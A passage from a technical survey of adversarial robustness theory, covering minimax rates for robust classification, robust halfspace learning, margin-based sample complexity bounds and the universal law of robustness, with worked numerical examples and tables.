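The hardest distribution has intervals of width s = r^(1/(β+1)), which makes the two costs equal, and it has as many of them as the low-noise condition allows, about s^(αβ − 1). Multiplying this number by the cost per interval gives ψ(r) for αβ < 1. With β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, there are about three intervals of width 0.1, each with a cost of 0.01, so the total cost is about 0.03. With r = 0.0001, there are about ten intervals of width 0.01, and the total cost is about 0.001.

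If αβ > 1, a single crossing already gives a cost of order r. The logarithmic case comes from a function that oscillates ever faster as it approaches a point, on intervals that halve in width. Each interval contributes the same amount, r, until s^(β+1) falls below r, which takes a number of intervals proportional to log(1/r). The total cost is therefore of order r log(1/r).

### Why classification needs more smoothing than regression

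A classifier that achieves the optimal rate must remove small details without blurring large ones. Zhang and colleagues analyse one that divides the cube into rectangular cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell by least squares, and predicts the positive label where the polynomial is at least one half.

Wider cells average over more inputs, which reduces the effect of noise, but they approximate η less well. Without an adversary, the best width balances these two errors. An adversary is another reason to widen the cells, because fitting narrow cells separately can create many small pieces of boundary. When αβ < 1 and the smoothness is the same in every coordinate, cells of width s expose a share of inputs of order r s^(αβ − 1) to the adversary. The approximation error is about s^(β(1+α)). The two are equal at s = r^(1/(β+1)), the same width as in the lower bound.

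In adversarial regression, the corresponding width is only of order r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the width is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for classification. This is because a small wiggle in a regression estimate causes only a small error, whereas in classification even a tiny wiggle that crosses one half creates a new piece of boundary, and there can be a full error at every input within r of it.

The best widths depend on how smooth η is, which nobody knows in practice. The method therefore holds back about n/log n of the training inputs, or about 1,090 out of 10,000. It fits a classifier to the rest for every combination of widths 1, ½, ¼ and so on, down to about r, and keeps the one with the lowest adversarial error on the held-back inputs. One can also repeat this over several random splits and take a majority vote of the chosen classifiers. Zhang and colleagues call the result ALPHA and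 prove that it reaches the optimal rate even when the smoothness and α are unknown, provided αβ̄ is less than d. The proof assumes that one can calculate the adversarial error on each held-back input exactly.

### How much accuracy must robustness cost?

Erasing details sacrifices ordinary accuracy. To measure the trade-off, Zhang and colleagues put a budget on the expected ordinary excess risk and calculate the best adversarial excess risk within it. Their theorem covers β_min ≤ 1 and αβ_min < 1. For one dimension, β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, ignoring constants and assuming plenty of data, it gives these values:

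| Budget for ordinary excess risk | Adversarial cost |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

With a tight budget, the classifier must keep nearly all the detail of the Bayes boundary and remain exposed. As the budget grows, it can use wider cells and erase more of that detail. Beyond 0.032, erasing more would reduce accuracy by more than it reduces exposure.

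If r is in a certain range, therefore, no method can achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best adversarial rate over the whole class of distributions. For β = 1 and α = ½ in one dimension, this range lies between n^(−2/3) and 1. The conflict can be mild. At r = n^(−1/2), requiring the best ordinary rate multiplies the adversarial excess risk by about n^(1/24), or only 1.8 for a million training inputs.

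The discussion so far applies to overlapping classes, where η passes continuously through one half in a region with many inputs. When a wide enough gap separates the classes, the boundary can run through the gap, and no input is then close enough for a perturbation to push it across.

### Simulations and a medical dataset

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with perturbations of size r up to 0.08 and averaged each result over 100 repetitions. In the first simulation, 400 training inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, and η(x) = ½ + ¼(2x − 1)|2x − 1|. This function is so flat in the middle that η is between 0.49 and 0.51 for a fifth of inputs. When they chose the cell width to minimise ordinary error, the boundary susceptibility probability rose sharply with r. Choosing it to minimise adversarial error kept susceptibility much lower and reduced ordinary accuracy only modestly.

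In a second simulation, η was rough in one coordinate and linear in the other. Allowing different widths for the two coordinates reduced adversarial risk at small r, but the advantage shrank as r grew. A third simulation, with 3,000 inputs, reproduced the three stages of the trade-off. It used the true adversarial risk to choose between fitted classifiers, so it supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that a practical method can achieve it.

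Zhang and colleagues also compared ALPHA with two nearest-neighbour methods (adversarial pruning and the 2018 method that cleans the training set for one neighbour) and two ways of training neural networks (standard adversarial training and TRADES). They used 200 to 600 training inputs in the unit square and a Bayes boundary of three parallel lines. ALPHA had the lowest adversarial risk for small and moderate perturbations, but was only competitive for larger ones.

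The opening formula may explain this. At r = 0.08, 48% of the inputs lie within r of one of the three boundary lines, and the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk is about 56%. Always predicting the same label has a lower risk, 50%, so keeping the true boundary is no longer worthwhile and a better method can gain little. The comparison also favours ALPHA, because the data come from the kind of distribution it was designed for.

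The test on real data used 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant, with three measurements of cell nuclei as inputs. Zhang and colleagues replaced each measurement with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.08 in one measurement moves a case past about 8% of the training cases. They trained every method for perturbations of 0.08 and averaged the test error over 17 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.08.

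| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.35% |
| Adversarial training of a network | 6.79% |
| TRADES | 7.01% |
| Adversarial pruning, nearest neighbours | 8.92% |
| Cleaned training set, one neighbour | 9.61% |

ALPHA's lead over the networks came mainly from the larger perturbations. The error at each size is the share of test cases for which a common pool of attacks could cause a misclassification, so the true adversarial risks may be higher. Each test case also has only three measurements, far fewer than the hundreds of pixels in an image, and the statistical term in the rate worsens quickly as d grows.

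### Halfspaces and computing time

A classifier with a short boundary is useful only if an algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies this problem for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. Lange and Vasilyan call the boundary susceptibility probability the *boundary volume*. For a standard Gaussian distribution in any number of dimensions, a flat boundary has a boundary volume of at most about 0.8r, or 0.8% for r = 0.01. More generally, the boundary volume is at most of order r for log-concave distributions with equal variance in all directions and thin enough tails.

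A method that returns the best halfspace would therefore be robust automatically. But when no halfspace fits the labels perfectly, the fastest known method that comes close to the best halfspace's error returns the sign of a polynomial, whose boundary can be far larger. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of many coordinates. Changing the sign of any one coordinate flips the label, so with 100 coordinates, a perturbation of size r can flip it unless all 100 are more than r from zero. At r = 0.01, about 55% of Gaussian inputs can have their labels flipped.

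Their algorithm repairs this in three steps:

1. It fits a polynomial to the labels, subject to limits on how much random perturbations change its value.
2. It converts the polynomial into labels, using up to four different thresholds in parallel slabs of the input space. The number of slabs has to stay small because each division between them adds boundary.
3. It estimates how often random perturbations change the label at an input, and switches the label there if they do so too often. This removes isolated spots of the wrong label, much as erasing does in the minimax argument.

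For any target accuracy ε, the ordinary error exceeds the best halfspace's by at most a constant times ε, and the boundary volume is of order r + ε. Like the bound of Zhang and colleagues, the guarantee has one term for ordinary error and one for exposure, but its benchmark is the best halfspace rather than the Bayes classifier. If the true boundary is strongly curved, even the best halfspace may have a high error.

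The running time and the number of training inputs both grow as d raised to an exponent of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so the algorithm is a theoretical result. The fastest known method without a robustness guarantee has the same exponent, up to those factors, so robustness adds little to the running time for this problem.

The classifier's structure also makes certificates possible. Assuming that randomness doesn't make efficient algorithms fundamentally more powerful, Lange and Vasilyan describe an efficient check that rejects an input whenever moving it by up to r could change its label. For classifiers trained with their method, the share of inputs rejected is of order r + ε. A user can therefore verify robustness without trusting whoever trained the classifier, but must still trust them about its accuracy.

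## How much data and how many parameters does a robust classifier need?

A flat boundary in d dimensions has about d free weights, and the number of training inputs needed to learn it generally grows in proportion to d. SVMs nevertheless learn from modest training sets in feature spaces with billions of dimensions because of the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest input. If some boundary has a large enough margin, the amount of data required depends on the margin and not on d.

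### Why a margin removes the dimension

A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of points if it can give them every possible labelling, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Linear classifiers without an offset have a VC dimension of d, because they can label d perpendicular vectors in any way.

The *fat-shattering dimension* counts a labelling only if the scores produce it with a margin. A class of score functions γ-shatters a set of points if we can fix a threshold t(x) for each point x so that, for every labelling of the points, some function in the class is at least t(x) + γ at every positive point and at most t(x) − γ at every negative one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

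For linear scores w·x with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and inputs of length at most R, this dimension is at most (R/γ)². *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026, preprint) shows that all the thresholds can be zero for a wide range of classes, including this one. Suppose, then, that the class γ-shatters k points x₁, …, x_k with all thresholds zero. For any choice of signs sᵢ, some w satisfies sᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities gives w·(Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ) ≥ kγ, so the vector Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ has length at least kγ. If the signs are random, the cross terms in its squared length average to zero, so its average squared length is Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² ≤ kR². Therefore k²γ² ≤ kR², or k ≤ (R/γ)².

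With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the dimension is at most 100, even if the space has a billion dimensions. One hundred perpendicular unit vectors reach this limit, because w = Σᵢ sᵢxᵢ/10 has length 1 and gives each a functional margin of 0.1.

The amount of data needed depends on the fat-shattering dimension D of the class of functions. If some function in the class classifies every possible input with a functional margin of at least γ, the best training method needs of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε inputs to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ. For D = 100 and an error of 1%, it needs of order 10,000 inputs.

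Only the ratio R/γ matters, so a wide gap can be worthless if the inputs are long. In an earlier example, a boundary based on 10,000 coordinates of noise was about 10 away from the nearest of 100 training inputs, yet half of its predictions for new inputs were wrong. The inputs in that example have a length of about 100, so (R/γ)² is about 100, which is also the number of training inputs.

### The tightest margin bound

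Real training sets usually include a few inputs close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, also a preprint, prove a bound that allows for them. Take inputs of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length 1, and let M be the share of the n training inputs with a functional margin of at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

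error ≤ M + c [ √( M ( ln(e/M)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ],

where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Since the bound holds for every γ at once, we can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the terms in brackets but raises M.

For n = 100,000, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.008 if M = 0 and 0.022 if M = 5%. The previous best bound, by Grønlund and colleagues (2020), gives 0.012 and 0.036, although its constant may differ. Larsen and Schalburg acknowledge that the improvement is small, but the new bound matches a lower bound that Grønlund and colleagues had already proved. For some distributions, there is a weight vector whose error exceeds M by this much, up to a constant factor, so no general bound based on the same quantities can be much better.

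The proof gives another reason why the bound does not depend on the input dimension. It uses a random matrix to map the inputs and weights into k dimensions, then rounds the new weight vector to a point on a grid. If k is a large enough multiple of 1/γ², up to logarithms, these steps change most functional margins by less than γ/2, so a classifier with a wide gap still gives most inputs the same labels. The grid has about e^(ck) relevant points, which is independent of the original dimension and small enough to bound the error at all of them together. Earlier proofs added the error that rounding causes on the training data to the error it causes on new data, but Larsen and Schalburg show that the two largely cancel.

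### Lipschitz classifiers in a general metric space

The argument with random signs relies on dot products. The Lipschitz classifiers of von Luxburg and Bousquet use only distances, and the amount of data needed to train them depends on the dimension even when there is a margin.

Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, bound the fat-shattering dimension of the class of all scores with Lipschitz constant L. If the class γ-shatters a set with thresholds of zero, for any two points in the set some score is at least γ at one and at most −γ at the other. The two points must therefore be at least 2γ/L apart, so the dimension is at most the number of points that fit into the space at that spacing. Ashlagi and colleagues show that the dimension equals this number.

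The table compares the two classes on the unit ball with γ = 0.1 and L = 1. A volume argument gives the last column. With fewer than 5^d points, balls of radius 0.2 around them could not cover the unit ball, so there would be room for another point.

| Dimension d | Linear scores | Lipschitz scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | at least 25 |
| 5 | 5 | at least 3,125 |
| 10 | 10 | at least 9.8 million |
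| 1,000 | 100 | at least 10⁶⁹⁸ |

The exponent depends on the space the data occupy, which Gottlieb and colleagues measure by its *doubling dimension*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of half-radius balls needed to cover any ball. If the data have diameter Δ and doubling dimension D, the fat-shattering dimension is at most (LΔ/γ)^D. Data on a low-dimensional surface can have a small D even if each input has thousands of coordinates.

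For some distributions, the one-neighbour rule does need exponentially many training inputs, because its error stays above a fixed constant until their number, n, approaches (L + 1)^D. But for noise-free labels, Gottlieb and colleagues' error bound falls almost as fast as 1/n once n passes a critical size of order (LΔ)^D, with scores scaled to reach 1 on the data. The classical analysis gave a rate of n^(−1/(D+1)). With D = 10, cutting the error tenfold takes 10¹¹ times as much data at the classical rate, but only a little over ten times as much under the newer bound.

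### When the triangle inequality is enough

Some classes avoid this requirement in every metric space if the margin is large enough. Ashlagi and colleagues start with classifiers that label inputs within distance r of a centre as positive and inputs more than R away as negative, with no data in between. On a sphere, the positive region is a cap cut off by a flat boundary, so these classifiers generalise linear ones with a margin.

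If R is at least 3r, the class cannot shatter any two points x and x′. Labelling both positive requires a centre within r of each, so x and x′ must be at most 2r apart. Labelling x positive and x′ negative requires a centre within r of x and more than 3r from x′, so x and x′ must be more than 2r apart. These requirements contradict each other, so the VC dimension is at most 1, and the number of training inputs needed for a given error does not depend on the space.

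Below the threshold, the class can be impossible to learn. Let r = 1 and R = 2, and take infinitely many points a₁, a₂, …, all 1.6 apart. For every finite set of these points, add a centre at distance 1 from its members and 2.2 from the remaining points, with the centres also 1.6 apart. These distances obey the triangle inequality, because 2.2 is less than 1 + 1.6 and 1.6 is less than 1 + 1. Every labelling of every finite set of points has a centre that produces it, so the VC dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough.

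A similar threshold exists for a richer class, the weighted sums of distances to chosen points, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. One example is half the distance to one point minus half the distance to another, which has a flat boundary in ordinary space. In spaces of diameter at most 1, the class is learnable whenever the margin γ is at least 1/3, but for every smaller γ there is some such space where it is not. This can happen only in a space that is not *totally bounded*, meaning that for some radius, no finite number of balls of that radius covers it. In a totally bounded space, even the full class of Lipschitz scores is learnable at every margin.

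This doesn't explain why SVMs work, since linear classifiers in an infinite-dimensional feature space are learnable at every margin even though the space is not totally bounded. Ashlagi and colleagues show by counterexample that learning with small margins can't always be reduced to linear classification by mapping inputs to vectors. By a theorem of Mendelson and Schechtman, if linear classification with a margin is learnable in a complete normed space, its fat-shattering dimension grows no faster than some power of 1/γ. The counterexample is the class of all functions on the whole numbers whose absolute value at m is at most 1/ln m. These functions can take any combination of signs with margin γ at the numbers up to e^(1/γ), so the dimension is about e^(1/γ). This is about 22,000 for γ = 0.1 and 485 million for γ = 0.05, compared with 100 and 400 for linear scores. The dimension is finite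 at every margin but grows faster than any power of 1/γ, so no mapping into a learnable normed space can represent the class, even if scores may be off by constant factors.

The example is artificial. At a margin of 0.1, all the data must lie among the first 22,000 or so whole numbers, so a learner only has to memorise their labels. The example disproves the general claim but doesn't show that any practical margin method lacks a linear explanation.

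### Why robust accuracy can need more data

All these bounds concern ordinary error. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows that robust accuracy can require far more data than ordinary accuracy does, even when some linear classifier has perfect robust accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe each distribution by its aspect ratio ρ, the l2 diameter of the data divided by the largest l2 margin that a linear classifier can achieve. Vapnik showed that the hard-margin SVM's expected ordinary error is at most a constant times ρ²/n, which doesn't depend on the dimension d. For adversarial risk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every training method, every n and every ρ above 20, there is a distribution with aspect ratio at most ρ on which the expected risk is at least a constant times d/n, even though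 a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. The result holds for perturbations in every lp norm with p > 1, including l2 and l-infinity. For ρ = 25, d = 100,000 and a target error of 1%, ignoring constants, ordinary accuracy takes about 62,500 training inputs and robust accuracy takes 10 million.

The difference comes from how precisely the boundary must be placed. Suppose positive inputs lie on the line x₁ = 0.1 and negative ones on x₁ = −0.1, with x₂ spread evenly between −1 and 1. Any boundary that stays between the two lines has perfect ordinary accuracy, including the slightly tilted x₁ = 0.05x₂. But if inputs can move by 0.1, only the boundary x₁ = 0 is perfectly robust. The tilted boundary is less than 0.1 from about half of the inputs, so its robust accuracy is about 50%. In d dimensions, the boundary can tilt in d − 1 directions, and only training inputs near the edges of the two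 classes help rule out the wrong tilts. The number of such inputs needed grows with d.

Earlier work had not separated the two problems in this way. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that the VC dimension of linear classification is d + 1 with or without an adversary. This implies a lower bound of order d/n in both cases, but the distributions used to prove it need not have a wide margin. Other studies found that robust learning needs more data when the classes are overlapping Gaussians. The amount of extra data depends on the ratio between the lowest possible adversarial risk and the lowest ordinary error. The adversarial risk is the higher of the two for overlapping Gaussians, but both are zero when the classes are separated.

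The gap closes when the classes are further apart than robustness requires. Suppose each possible input is expanded into the ball of its allowed perturbations, and γ_r is the largest l2 margin of a linear classifier on these balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply adversarial training to the perceptron, which adds each misclassified input, multiplied by its label, to the weight vector. The expected adversarial risk is then at most a constant times ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is the l2 diameter of the expanded data divided by γ_r.

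Suppose the two lines in the example are at x₁ = 0.3 and x₁ = −0.3 instead. For l2 perturbations of size 0.1, γ_r is 0.2 and ρ_r² is about 131. ρ_r² rises to about 620 at size 0.2 and about 71,000 at size 0.29. It becomes infinite at size 0.3, where only one boundary is perfectly robust and the lower bound of order d/n can apply.

Although d does not appear in the upper bound, the bound can still depend on d through ρ_r. An l-infinity ball of radius r has an l2 diameter of 2r√d. For d = 3,072 and r = 8/255, that is about 3.5, which may be more than the diameter of the original data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a kernel version of the bound, which measures the expanded data in feature space. This version assumes that training can find the worst perturbation of each input, but there is no simple formula for that perturbation when the score is curved.

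### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A model with enough data may still be too small to fit it smoothly. Fitting n labels exactly generally takes only about n parameters, just as solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels with a small Lipschitz constant takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the input dimension.

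Their theorem concerns real-valued labels between −1 and 1 and squared error. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose that a class of functions has p parameters of at most polynomial size in n and d, that the functions depend smoothly enough on their parameters, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition explained below. With high probability, every function in the class whose average squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least

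(ε/σ) √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The norm is l2, and the inputs are scaled to have a typical length of about 1.

The table shows this for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, which match the number of training images and the input dimension of CIFAR-10. In this example, the labels are fair coin tosses that the model fits perfectly, so ε/σ = 1.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (p = n) | 55.4 |
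| 500,000 | 17.5 |
| 5 million | 5.5 |
| 153.6 million (p = nd) | 1 |

A perfect fit gives a score of 1 or −1 at each training input, so the certified radius |f(x)|/L, where L is the global Lipschitz constant, is about 0.018 for p = n and can be about 1 for p = nd. The smaller model may still be robust, because the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary.

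The proof starts with a function f chosen before anyone sees the data. Isoperimetry states that an L-Lipschitz function of a random input is rarely far from its average:

P( |f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

To fit coin-toss labels, f must be close to 1 at about half of the inputs and close to −1 at the others. At least one of these two values is at least 1 away from the average of f. The chance that f takes that value at one input is therefore at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants, and the chance that f fits all n inputs is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Among N such functions, one is likely to fit only if log N is at least about nd/L². A class with p bounded parameters behaves like one with about eᵖ functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

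A model can reach this limit by storing the training set as a sum of smooth bumps, one centred at each training input xᵢ with height yᵢ. Random inputs on a sphere are almost certainly far enough apart for this sum to fit every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The sum has n(d + 1) parameters, the coordinates and labels of the training data, which a nearest-neighbour classifier also stores. For smaller p, first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

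Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit. The preprint *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which random features models remained sensitive to perturbations no matter how many parameters they had.

### What label noise and isoperimetry contribute

The law fails without label noise. For example, if each label equals the first coordinate of the input, a single weight fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of 1. When labels are noisy, fitting them closely means matching random values that no fixed smooth function could predict. The law therefore applies only to models that fit the training data more closely than the true average label for each input does, so it need not apply to a model whose training stops at the noise level.

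For a perfect fit, the bound is also weaker when the labels are less noisy, because ε = σ² and the factor ε/σ therefore equals σ. If 10% of otherwise certain labels are flipped, σ is 0.6 and the bound for p = n is 33 instead of 55. With 1% flipped, it is 11.

The factor d comes from isoperimetry, a condition satisfied by Gaussian inputs, uniform inputs on a sphere or cube, and mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions. Real images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For data on certain positively curved surfaces, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d, and they hope that something similar is true of images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not assume isoperimetry. According to Peter, its bound for any distribution on a bounded region is of order ε√(n/p), without the d, so it imposes almost no restriction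 when p = n. A second bound applies for any number of parameters, but it grows only like n^(1/d), which is about 1.004 for the CIFAR-10 figures.

In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an assumed intrinsic dimension of 15 to 150, the law would require about 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about 1 billion. But the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images under l-infinity perturbations, whereas the law concerns the l2 Lipschitz constant of a function that fits the training set.

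The unknown constants matter too. Peter's proof of the original law includes explicit constants, which he did not try to optimise. For Gaussian inputs with n = p = 50,000 and d = 3,072, they give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of at most 0.055, compared with 55 if the constants are ignored. The figures in the table therefore show how the requirement scales, not how large a particular network must be.

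### A law for the distance to the boundary

A score's Lipschitz constant changes when the score is rescaled, so von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average robustness radius in l2 instead. They allow classifiers to be discontinuous, as networks with rounded weights or activations often are.

The theorem covers a finite class, with p now defined as the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. This is of the same order as the number of parameters if each parameter is stored with limited precision. Assume isoperimetry, p ≥ n and some mild regularity conditions. If even the best classifier in the class has an ordinary error above zero, because of label noise or because the class is too limited, then with high probability any classifier whose training error is lower than that by ε has an average radius of at most order

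(1/ε) √(p/(nd)),

apart from a second term that matters little in high dimensions. Ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε, the CIFAR-10 figures give 0.018 for p = n and 1 for p = nd.

This is closer to robust accuracy than the original law. If the average radius is 0.018, at most 10% of inputs can have a radius of 0.18 or more, so robust accuracy against perturbations of size 0.18 is at most 10%. Without the regularity conditions, von Berg and colleagues give a weaker bound of order p/(n√d). This bound no longer rules out an average radius of order 1 once p reaches n√d, which is about 2.8 million parameters in this example.

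For infinite classes, they use a different measure, based on the gaps between a network's scores relative to the scores' smoothness. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures increased with network width and followed a similar pattern to test accuracy. These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that robustness causes the better accuracy, because wider networks also differ from narrow ones in other ways.

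### Other data and unrestricted weights

Peter extends the original law to more kinds of inputs and functions. Inputs may come from a mixture whose parts concentrate to different degrees, in which case the average degree replaces the worst one. Inputs may also form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before. A function may have several outputs, and the bound is no weaker if one adds up the squared Lipschitz constants of the outputs.

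The fourth extension allows inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits, including many log-concave distributions. The rate stays the same, but the theorem requires p to be at most about 16n, and Peter proves that some such limit is necessary. The theorem therefore shows that small models cannot fit such data smoothly, but it doesn't cover the range near p = nd, where a smooth fit should become possible.

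Bubeck and Sellke also had to assume that the parameters have bounded size. They show that this assumption is necessary with three or more layers by constructing three-layer networks with enormous weights for which the law fails. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that a network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever the size of its weights. This is the same rate as before, since the network has about md parameters.

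*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026), also a preprint, proves the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which outputs max(t, 0). The inputs must be Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions. For n = 50,000 and m = 500, the conjectured rate is 10. The logarithmic factor reduces it to about 2, ignoring unknown constants.

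Networks can't be counted by their parameters when the weights can be enormous, so Shmalo counts the functions they compute. Each ReLU neuron makes the function's slope jump along a flat surface. Two neurons with different surfaces can't cancel each other's jumps, because most points on one surface are not on the other. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope can't jump by more than 2L, however large the original weights were. The functions can therefore be rewritten with bounded parameters, and the earlier counting argument works again.

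When the inputs are well separated in high dimensions, a ReLU network with 2n neurons can fit all n labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, so about one neuron per training input is necessary and sufficient, up to a logarithmic factor. It is not known whether that factor is necessary for ReLU networks. Smooth activations have no kinks to measure, and for them the conjecture remains open except for very narrow networks.
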